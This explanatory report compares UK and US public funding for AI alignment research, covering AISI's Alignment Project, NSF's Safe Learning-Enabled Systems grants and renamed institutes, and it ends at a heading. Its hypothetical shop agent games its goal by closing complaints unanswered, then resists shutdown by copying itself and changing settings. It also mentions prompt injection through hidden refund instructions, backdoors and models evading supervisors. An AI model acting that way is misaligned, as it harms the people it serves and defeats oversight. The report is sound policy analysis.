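# Government funding for AI alignment research: the UK Alignment Project and the US federal programmes

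## Two institutes, their new names and their mandates

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The companies that build the systems do much of it, and private donors fund a good part of the rest. Governments became involved late, and the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public institute for AI safety in November 2023. In 2025 each government removed "safety" from its institute's name. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

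On 30 July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international grant fund for alignment research. CAISI set up no such fund, although in June 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, a programme for universities that partly overlaps with the Alignment Project. By then officials in both countries described AI risk largely as a matter of security. Whether the two countries still funded alignment differently, and if so why, depends partly on which risks each government meant by security and partly on who in each country had money to give.

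### Misalignment, misuse and attack

Suppose a small online shop hands its customer emails to an AI agent, a program that can take actions such as issuing refunds as well as write text. The owner tells the agent to reduce the number of open complaints. It starts marking complaints as resolved without answering them, which lowers the number in a way nobody wanted. This is an example of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, without any outside attacker.

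Loss of control goes further, and means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the shop example, the owner notices the unanswered complaints and tells the agent to stop, but cannot make it, because it has copied itself to another account or changed the settings she would use to switch it off. She could presumably end the problem by calling the hosting company, but researchers who worry about loss of control have in mind far more capable systems, with access to far more than a mailbox.

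AI can also harm the same shop without being misaligned. If the owner asks the agent to write fake bank emails and it complies, this is misuse, because the agent is doing what its user wants and the harm comes from her. A stranger could also send in a complaint with hidden text telling the agent to refund him £500. If the agent obeys, the shop has suffered a kind of outside attack that researchers call prompt injection.

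The UK government has treated misuse and loss of control as separate concerns since 2023, when its introduction to that year's AI Safety Summit listed them separately and associated loss of control with "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned". The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* also distinguishes hostile people who misuse AI from developers who lose control of it. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* treats outside attacks separately, noting that someone can take over "the actions or goals of otherwise benign AI systems" by tampering with training data or planting instructions in what a system reads.

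These distinctions matter for funding because a grant to protect the shop from hidden instructions does not pay anyone to find out why the agent closed complaints unprompted. But the categories overlap. Software that watches the agent and blocks suspicious actions could catch both the false closures and the stolen refund, and it may be hard to tell from the outside which of the two has happened. AISI defines its work on autonomous systems to include both misuse that escalates out of control and harmful action without meaningful human oversight. A research programme with "security" or "robustness" in its title may therefore fund some alignment research, and the only way to tell how much is to look at its projects.

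### Who authorises the money

In the UK, Parliament votes money to government departments within limits that the Treasury sets at periodic spending reviews. A minister can then put part of a department's programme budget (money for activities rather than running costs) into a fund without a new law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded AISI this way.

AISI funds outside researchers through grant agreements and monitors their work fairly closely. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out the conditions of one earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund of March 2025. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £200,000. AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants revise their proposals, and the institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones. University researchers can also apply to the research councils, public funders that choose projects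 largely on the advice of other academics. Ministers set the councils' overall budgets but do not pick the projects.

It can be hard to tell how much of the money ministers announce is for any one kind of research. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget included another £500 million for work ranging from testing advanced AI to protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no separate figure for alignment.

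On 22 July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department behind the Alignment Project, and spread its functions across the government. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A renamed business department took on science and innovation. The fund's parent department therefore changed a week before the fund's first anniversary, and AISI no longer shares a department with the main science budget.

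The US Congress appropriates money agency by agency, in annual bills. It funds NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and NSF, an independent agency, through the same bill. It funds DARPA, which is part of the Defense Department, through the defence bill. The agencies also work differently. NIST has its own laboratories and staff scientists. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the foundation as a major federal funder of AI research that supports proposals from scientists, engineers and educators. DARPA's programme managers choose a technical problem and pay companies and universities to work on it.

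No single US federal body controls the budget for AI safety. CAISI is one office in an agency that mainly works on measurement, and comparing AISI with CAISI alone would leave out the two American bodies that regularly pay outside researchers. The mistake is easy to make because AISI and CAISI began as counterparts with almost the same name.

### Three changes of name

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the first name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name better matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", promised that the institute's tests would not be a barrier to market access, and set up a team to work with the Home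 Office on criminal uses of AI, including the production of child sexual abuse images.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name replaced "safety" with "standards" and "innovation", rather than with "security" as the British change did. The American institute's security language is in its mandate.

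The third change came from an order to federal agencies in general, not to either institute in particular. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", and to stop recognising the older term in official settings. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he launched his administration's AI plan. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea from there through a poll on Trump's social network on 19 September 2026 to a speech at the United Nations three days later, in which Trump declared that American documents would use "super intelligence" from then on.

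The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Statutes that use the term "artificial intelligence" therefore keep it, while the agencies that carry them out use another. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

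Agencies complied quickly. NIST's general web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new term in its title and was last modified the day after the signing. That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older abbreviation still appears in some of the institute's news items, such as its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

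Nothing in the order's known terms changes what anyone funds, but the new terminology can mislead readers. In alignment research, "superintelligence" has long meant a hypothetical system far more capable than any human being. Since September 2026, US official documents have used the same word for every AI system, including simple chatbots. An agency that reports spending on "super intelligence" research may therefore be paying for ordinary machine learning.

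### What the UK dropped and what it kept

The British mandate is scattered over a founding paper, ten days of ministerial statements in February 2025 and a later research agenda. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for the institute's first evaluations, meaning structured tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave:

- capabilities that could help people do harm, for example in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology;
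- effects on society, among them biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily a determined person can get round their safeguards;
- loss of control, where the paper named the ability to deceive human operators, to replicate autonomously and to adapt to human attempts to intervene.

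The institute's mandate stopped covering bias in February 2025. Kyle told his Munich audience that its scientists were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination, and were not looking into freedom of speech. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, contains the same exclusions and quotes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further and said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had.

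That is not quite right, because biased outputs and discrimination had been part of one of the four founding areas. Removing them was a real change, though perhaps a small one in practice. Kyle also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which the institute had never listed among its areas of work. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the department's own projects, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge, would cover bias instead.

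Loss of control is the more important case for alignment funding, and the February documents differ on it. The press release contains no reference to it. The release lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, all things people do with AI, and anyone who read only that document could fairly have concluded that the institute had become a misuse and crime unit. But in his speech, Kyle told the conference that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing oversight and control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

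The statement and letter that Kyle sent to Parliament on 24 February are milder than his speech and no longer use the word "catastrophic". But both keep the underlying point that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, which Kyle took from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This was a broad use of "security", the word Kyle had just added to the institute's name, because it included risks from AI systems with no enemy behind them, while a security risk usually involves an enemy.

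The institute's later research agenda shows that the UK dropped less than the change of name suggests and kept its work on loss of control. A dedicated team on autonomous systems studies whether models can subvert the measures meant to control them and how prone they are to "severely misaligned actions". The agenda also includes a set of 50 test tasks for autonomous replication, one of the three abilities in the founding paper's passage on loss of control. Some of the earlier work on society remains under the headings of societal resilience and human influence, which cover overreliance on AI, disruption of the labour market and emotional attachment to chatbots.

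Political emphasis on alignment and human control has since grown. AISI's current mission statement, in the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, is too general to show this, as it mentions only the risks of advanced AI and research to reduce them. But on 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He sought international agreement on four principles, the first of which describes alignment and the prevention of loss of control in everyday language, saying that AI "does what we want" and that people can step in when it goes wrong. On the same day, AISI published a letter to him about the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that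 they will work for more powerful systems.

### The American text

The US mandate is much easier to find, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets it out in a paragraph and six bullet points. In the version current in November 2026, the institute is first of all "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. It develops security guidelines for AI systems and helps companies with voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for weaknesses and foreign influence in the latter. It coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland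 security and intelligence agencies. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works for US dominance of international standards.

Much of this mandate overlaps with the British institute's. Both institutes test whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, both depend on companies' cooperation, and Kyle, too, told his institute to test models wherever they come from. The American institute differs in its commercial and diplomatic duties. The British founding paper contains nothing like a duty to secure national dominance of standards.

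The American text mentions neither misalignment nor loss of control, though how much this omission means is open to argument. The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so CAISI can still study misaligned behaviour, and its research blog has a post on cheating in tests of AI agents, which is similar to the shop agent's false closures. But the word "demonstrable" could narrow the mandate. Testers can already demonstrate that a model helps a novice with a cyberattack, or that it commits small misaligned acts. Nobody can demonstrate in advance the kind of loss of control that Kyle called catastrophic, so an official who wanted to keep CAISI away from the subject could cite that word.

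The text comes closest to misalignment in a clause on "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model act against its user. The clause concerns adversaries' systems, so the threat is an attack, in the sense used above, by a hostile developer. But a method that can find a goal that a foreign company has hidden in a model might also find one that arose by accident in training, so security research and alignment research overlap under the American mandate too.

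The texts also differ on support for outside research, a less noticed difference that may matter more for funding. From the start, the British institute was meant to drive "foundational AI safety research" with the help of outside researchers, and its founding paper envisaged both conducting and supporting work that others had neglected. The later agenda lists grants as one way to do this. CAISI's mandate provides for collaborative research with industry, but not for paying anyone outside the government to do research. It therefore gives American officials little basis for creating a fund like the Alignment Project, whatever their views on misaligned AI.

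However, that mandate applies to only one office in NIST. NSF and DARPA choose their programmes under their own authority and with their own appropriations, and NSF had invited proposals for research on safe AI before either institute existed.

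## The earlier US programme: NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

On 27 February 2023, NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme for research on machine-learning systems that can be shown with high confidence to be safe. This was about eight months before the UK and US governments announced their AI safety institutes and more than two years before the UK launched the Alignment Project. NSF's private partners were Open Philanthropy, a funder whose main focus areas include risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money Open Philanthropy directs.

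NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, had a planned budget of $20 million, split equally between fiscal 2023 and 2024. The deadlines were 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they also tested their methods on a working system. Only universities and non-profit research organisations in the United States could apply.

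Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Good Ventures usually pays the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the $5 million was probably their joint contribution. NSF would then have to provide the other $15 million. The private partners could observe the proposal review and read the reviewers' anonymous comments, but NSF alone decided which proposals to fund. The UK fund later drew on outside money too.

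According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, the call followed a year of negotiation with NSF, and Open Philanthropy's support was essential. One commenter there compared the $20 million to a year of worldwide spending on AI safety, citing an estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The programme was small for NSF, which put more than $800 million into AI in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The programme's $10 million a year was little more than 1% of that.

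### What NSF asked for

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on a fixed set of examples. A driving system can do well on such a test and still fail in a snowstorm if the examples contained no snow. NSF wanted systems that stay safe in rare and extreme conditions, and better ways to monitor them in use for unusual or unsafe behaviour. Since nobody can check every input, it accepted evidence from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told Federal News Network that the hard part was keeping software safe "even as it continues to adapt" to new data.

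Misalignment was within the programme's scope, though NSF did not use the word. Its examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fits the shop agent that closed complaints without answering them. NSF also invited work on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. The call covered "foundational" systems that others adapt to many uses, which include large language models. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. As written, the programme was therefore closer to alignment than to security, which one might not expect given CAISI's later mandate.

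The conditions for applicants favoured other subjects. Every team had to define precisely what safety meant for its whole system, list the assumptions about the environment that this safety depended on, and show how it would check the result. A team that works on drones can do this by setting a rule such as "never come within a metre of a wall" and testing it in a room. The shop's owner could write a comparable rule against closing unanswered complaints, but she would find it much harder to write one that covers everything she might object to. A good deal of alignment research exists because of that difficulty. The call also contains nothing about models that deceive their operators or resist human intervention, both of which the British institute's founding paper listed later the same year.

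NSF turned away proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. The LessWrong announcement described this as excluding research that would do much to make AI more capable. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that a project could qualify even if it made a model more aware of its own situation or produced insights more useful for building powerful systems than for making them safe. The commenter's reading fits the text better, because NSF's rule concerns how a project improves safety and doesn't limit its side effects.

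### The first eleven projects

NSF (2023) announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million for 11 projects, on 31 October 2023. It had planned nine awards and $10 million for the year. The table is based on NSF's short summaries of the projects.

| Universities | Aim of the research | Main application |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike what a system normally meets | Machine learning in general |
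| Princeton | Watch over autonomous systems and intervene when necessary | Self-driving cars, home robots |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Stress-test systems for rare or unexpected events | Power systems |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Give safety guarantees for systems that learn from rewards | Machine learning in general |
| Pennsylvania | Train a robot to follow precise safety rules | Kitchen robots |
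| Harvard | Give theoretical assurances that AI keeps to its intended behaviour | Generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Let systems adapt safely to unknown obstacles | Autonomous systems |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balance safety risks against the need to collect data | Systems in unknown environments |
| Virginia | Find rare scenarios in which software fails, then correct it | Self-driving cars |
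| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assess safety under uncertainty | Autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Check and enforce limits on what AI generates | Generative AI |

Only the Harvard and UCLA projects are about generative AI, which includes chatbots. Most of the others are about physical infrastructure or machines that move.

The kitchen robot is typical of the larger group. The University of Pennsylvania's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes how Rajeev Alur and three colleagues planned to teach a robot to cook pasta and set a table. They would first specify in a logical language what the robot must do, in what order, and what it must avoid. Example images would link the terms in that specification to what the robot saw, so that it could tell whether water was boiling or had spilled. The team would also enable the robot to recognise when it was uncertain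 and to check its work as it went along. Finally, they would create situations designed to make it fail, first in simulation and then in a mock kitchen, because a failure there does much less harm than one in somebody's home.

The Nebraska and Augusta team works on a similar problem for vehicles. Augusta University's award abstract, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, concerns accidental failures such as collisions with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The team wants to combine yes-or-no judgements of whether a system is safe with numerical measures of how safe it is. Safety is hard to assess because learned components, such as one that recognises objects and one that steers, can each work well alone and still cause an accident together.

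Researchers at UCLA and Illinois set out to develop algorithms that check and enforce safety limits on AI that produces its output in sequence, as language models do. The stated benefits include aligning AI with "human values and societal norms", and this is the only one of the 11 NSF summaries that uses any form of the word "align". The phrase appears alongside preventing bias and building public trust, so it is weak evidence of what the team studies. The Harvard project is closer to the core of alignment research. Its researchers proposed checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, with mathematical assurances that the systems will not stray from their intended behaviour in the near or long term.

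The robotics projects may still be of some use for alignment. Princeton's supervisor watches a robot and steps in when it is about to do something unsafe. This resembles the methods of AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system within set bounds even if it may be misaligned. But unlike a home robot, a capable language model might try to get past its supervisor, and a safeguard designed for accidents could fail against a system that looks for gaps in it. Nothing in NSF's summaries suggests that the first grants, except possibly Harvard's, covered this case.

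### The second round

Less is public about the awards that followed the January 2024 deadline. NSF had planned another $10 million, but an official total for the awards it made is hard to find, so only the first $10.9 million of the programme's $20 million is firm. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers who work on machines run by software, lists two grants from the second round, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. One funds Tianyi Zhang at Purdue University to test and repair the software of self-driving vehicles in near-collisions. The other funds Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech to combine two ways for a machine to learn: from a model of its surroundings, and directly from experience without one. The CPS-VO abstract presents this as a basis for future systems with "embodied intelligence", meaning physical machines. Because the list is kept by and for researchers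 in that field, the two grants do not show that the whole round focused on physical machines.

### The 2025 workshop

On 26 February 2025 the funded researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania with specialists in language models and machine-learning theory. Six NSF staff members attended, including Littman. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) set out the results that June. It acknowledges that most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, from engineering that combines software with machinery, or from formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. The organisers invited the other specialists because they thought the programme's community was too narrow for the problem.

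The participants' proposed agenda would make safety a main goal of system design from the start, alongside accuracy. Four working groups discussed how to define safety, design for it, check it, and deal with attacks. The first group found no single definition. For a drone, safety might mean not hitting the ceiling, while for a system's users it might also mean that the system can explain itself. Some participants held that a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

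The group on checking described limits to proof that are a problem for a programme that asked for high confidence. Formal verification can prove that a small neural network behaves safely even in the worst case. The standard example is a family of networks that keep drones from colliding. But these methods do not scale well, and Alur and colleagues note that strong mathematical bounds are difficult to achieve in practice for large language models. Probabilistic guarantees are easier to obtain, but they can miss rare events, and they depend on assumptions about a system's inputs that may prove false once it is in use.

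Language models were more prominent in this agenda than in the first awards, as were attacks, which NSF had excluded from the programme. The researchers recommended more work on AI agents that use tools, on groups of agents that cooperate or compete, and on models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company had released the month before. They also wanted more interpretability research, but warned that current studies were sometimes limited to toy examples and that the findings could help attackers. The summary of research directions includes nothing about models that deceive their developers or escape human control. The community had widened, but its idea of safety still overlapped only partly with alignment as AISI understands it.

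Alur and colleagues also argued that safety is a good subject for government-funded academic research, because it is difficult to earn money from and the AI industry therefore gives it a lower priority. The argument is plausible for proofs and general theory, but weaker for problems that annoy paying customers, which companies have good commercial reasons to fix.

### Why the programme ended

NSF has archived both the call and the programme's web page. The page contains no explanation and does not point to a successor.

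The best-documented reason the competition closed is that NSF never planned more than two rounds. The 2023 call limited how many awards one person could hold "through the life of this program (FY 2023 – FY 2024)". HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a commercial copy of the federal grant notice, gives an archive date of 15 February 2024, thirty days after the last deadline. That was almost a year before Donald Trump returned to office, so his administration did not close the competition.

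A planned end does not explain why NSF did not renew the programme. Some of the researchers may have hoped for more rounds, since Alur and colleagues refer to the "first two iterations" of the call. Money was getting tighter. Congress cut NSF's budget for fiscal 2024, the year of the second round, as FedScoop reported. According to ExecutiveGov, Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, told lawmakers during the debate over the next budget that deeper cuts would leave more AI proposals unfunded. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress declined.

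None of this links the budget to this programme in particular, and the sums involved make it doubtful that cuts alone prevented a renewal. NSF's computing directorate, which ran the competition, had about $1.04 billion in fiscal 2023, according to the Computing Research Association's analysis *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024). Another $10 million round would have taken about 1% of that, or less with a new private grant. A change of priorities after January 2025 could also have discouraged a renewal, but this is a guess based on the timing.

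NSF continued to fund related work through other channels. A $9 million grant to Northeastern University, nearly as large as the whole first round, supports a shared platform on which academics can study the internal computations of large language models. AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models*, a copy of NSF's award record, lists another grant of $594,753 for work on the unpredictable and sometimes harmful output of chatbots and image generators. In June 2026 NSF also became a partner in the DARPA-led AI Forge, the closest thing to a successor to the programme.

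Ziyu Yao of George Mason University, who took part in the 2025 workshop, received $674,100 over five years to study the internal mechanisms of language models (George Mason University, *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood*, 2026). Her grant comes from NSF's general scheme for promising early-career academics, which reserves no money for AI safety. A proposal like hers therefore competes with other computing research.

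## The Alignment Project: funders, rules and selection

The UK's Alignment Project funded only alignment research, so its applicants did not have to compete with researchers from the rest of computing, as Yao had to for her NSF grant. AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers in any country.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked how developers can design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security, and how people can stop a system that does attempt one. The owner of the online shop faces both questions on a smaller scale. She wants an agent that does not tend to close complaints unanswered or, failing that, a way to block the false closures. Unlike NSF, AISI did not require a precise definition of safety for the whole system. It accepted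 theory, experiments and even non-technical work, provided the project fitted the fund's priorities.

Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government also argued on commercial grounds that people's distrust of AI was holding back its adoption and that better alignment would remove this barrier.

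The Alignment Project's £15 million was a lot of money for such a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million, and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, paid for around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in all of 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that joined the Alignment Project as a funder, already had a larger programme for research of this kind, the £59 million Safeguarded AI.

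In addition to a grant, successful applicants could get cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offered up to £5 million in total support of this kind. Private investors offered venture capital to companies with commercial ideas for alignment, and AISI's researchers would advise each project while it ran.

The AWS credits were probably additional to the £15 million, although the launch announcement does not make this clear. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists them as an addition, and AISI told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute among their projects.

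### Who could apply, and on what terms

Universities, research bodies, non-profit organisations and companies could all apply. A university qualified if its country's main research funder would support it, and a charity qualified if it was registered in its home country. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirmed that researchers of any nationality could take part from any country, subject to financial and anti-money-laundering checks. NSF had accepted only American organisations. American academics could therefore get alignment funding from the UK, and teams from Yale, MIT and Stanford later did.

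The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation that would receive the money. This excluded most doctoral students from leading a project, although they could work on one. AISI offered to find hosts for independent researchers in some cases, but warned career changers that they were unlikely to succeed without evidence of relevant work.

Universities and charities received grants, while one of the private funders might instead invest in a company in exchange for a stake. UK subsidy law was one obstacle to giving companies grants. An organisation that sold goods or services could be ineligible if it had already received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support over three financial years.

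The grants covered all eligible costs, including salaries, software, travel and a share of office overheads. Recipients could not spend them on lobbying, staff training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, as it did with its Challenge Fund. A charity with two employees may struggle to pay a researcher for a month before claiming the money back, which a large university can do easily. AISI said it would consider one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances.

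AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly and six to 24 months for projects under the coalition in general. Four months is very short for academic research, since hiring a postdoctoral researcher can take that long. Several people asked about this at AISI's webinar for applicants in August 2025. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment time in their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone.

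Recipients kept the intellectual property in their results but had to give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it, which the project could pass on to others. Rules on permission to publish varied by funder, and AISI advised recipients to ask before releasing results.

### From 800 applications to 60 awards

Applicants to the Alignment Project had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. This was a short form with up to 500 words on the problem and their proposed solution, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on their budget. They also listed the five most relevant pieces of work by themselves and their collaborators.

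AISI first checked that her university was eligible and financially sound. One or more of its researchers then assessed the form against five criteria, all of which she had to meet:

- relevance, meaning that the project addressed the fund's priorities and showed a clear understanding of the problem;
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget;
- innovation, which ruled out small improvements to existing work;
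- actionability, or whether the project would have tangible results that people such as developers and policymakers could use;
- the team's ability to deliver the work with the resources it had asked for.

If she made the shortlist, AISI would assign one of its own researchers as her research sponsor, who would spend three or four weeks helping her improve the research question, method and budget. She would then submit a full proposal by 15 October. To avoid "advocacy bias", AISI did not allow her sponsor to sit on the panel that assessed it. A selection board would consider the panel's recommendations and make the funding decision. Each funder in the coalition could also review the proposal and score it by its own criteria.

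The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The success rate was at most 7.5% for all applications and about 59% for those shortlisted.

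AISI's own researchers therefore did most of the selecting. They turned down about seven in eight applications based on a short form, and the panel independent of the research sponsors saw only the rest. NSF and the British research councils rely much more on outside academics. AISI's alignment researchers know the subject well, while reviewers from, say, economics or pure mathematics may never have thought about it. But AISI's method let one team's view of which ideas are promising decide most of the outcome, in a programme meant to attract ideas from outside the field.

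AISI's timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, although 800 forms at the maximum length would come to nearly a million words. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback. The later stages may have taken longer than planned. AISI had intended to notify the winners by 19 November 2025, but the government did not announce the awards until 20 February 2026, at the end of an international AI summit in India.

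### The expert advisers

The AI Security Institute also appointed seven experts to advise on the fund's direction and research focus. Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Zico Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Andrea Lincoln is a theoretical computer scientist at Boston University. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. Marcelo Mattar studies psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

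The published rules do not give the advisers a vote on individual grants. This matters because one of the 60 awards went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. LawZero's project was one of three that AISI described in its announcement, which named Bengio as the founder but did not mention that he also advised the fund. AISI had told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first review onwards. It has not published how it did so in this case, though a sentence would have been enough. LawZero may well have deserved the grant, since Bengio is among the most cited scientists alive, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field.

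### How £15 million became £27 million

AISI received more good applications than it could afford to fund. Irving wrote on Bluesky that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 "very promising", which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million. He used the post to look for new funders.

In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million, slightly less than the lower end of Irving's range, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave the largest published sum, $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. Microsoft and several smaller funders joined at the same time.

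The table lists every funder that AISI has named, with its contribution where there is a public figure.

| Type of funder | Funder | Joined | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public money | AISI | July 2025 | No separate figure |
| UK public money | UK Research and Innovation, the body that oversees the research councils | July 2025 | No separate figure |
| UK public money | ARIA | July 2025 | No separate figure |
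| Other governments | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research charity CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million, for Canadian research only |
| Other governments | Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | No figure |
| Companies | AWS | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Companies | Anthropic | July 2025 | No figure |
| Companies | OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
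| Companies | Microsoft | February 2026 | No figure |
| Philanthropies and private investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | No figures |
| Philanthropies and private investors | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | No figures |

Only part of the £27 million is UK government spending, and the size of that part is the most important gap in the table. AISI leads the project and the government presents it as a British achievement, but neither has published how much UK taxpayers contributed. OpenAI's grant and the Canadian money together account for a little over £6 million. The remaining £21 million or so came from British public bodies, Australia, Microsoft, Anthropic, the philanthropies and perhaps AWS, in unknown proportions.

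Anthropic's contribution is particularly unclear. Transformer reported that Anthropic was providing computing resources alongside AWS, but the government's launch announcement credited only AWS. The project's website later offered researchers "API credits", which pay for the use of a company's models over the internet, and Anthropic may have contributed some of these.

The coalition also keeps its money in more than one account. Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, called it "a funding consortium" in a written answer to Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). CIFAR, which provided Canada's share, reserved it for Canadian researchers and ran the grants through its own programme. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four projects would each receive C$165,000 for one year, or C$660,000 in total, with a possible second year.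 If the limit is still C$1 million, CIFAR can afford to extend only two of the four at the same rate. Canadian applicants therefore had access to money that British applicants did not, and the other funders may have attached their own conditions.

Official descriptions of the £27 million also vary. In February 2026 the government called it money "now available", in March Narayan's answer gave the figure as "up to £27m", and by August AISI's website described it as money already awarded. Divided among 60 projects, £27 million is £450,000 each, but Irving's figures imply a lower average. If the gap he described was on top of the original £15 million, about 100 promising projects would have cost £28 million to £32 million, or roughly £300,000 each. The winners may have been more expensive than the rest, or their budgets may have grown as they worked with their sponsors. Alternatively, the £27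 million may include computing credits or money for venture investment, in which case the grants themselves came to less.

### AI companies as funders

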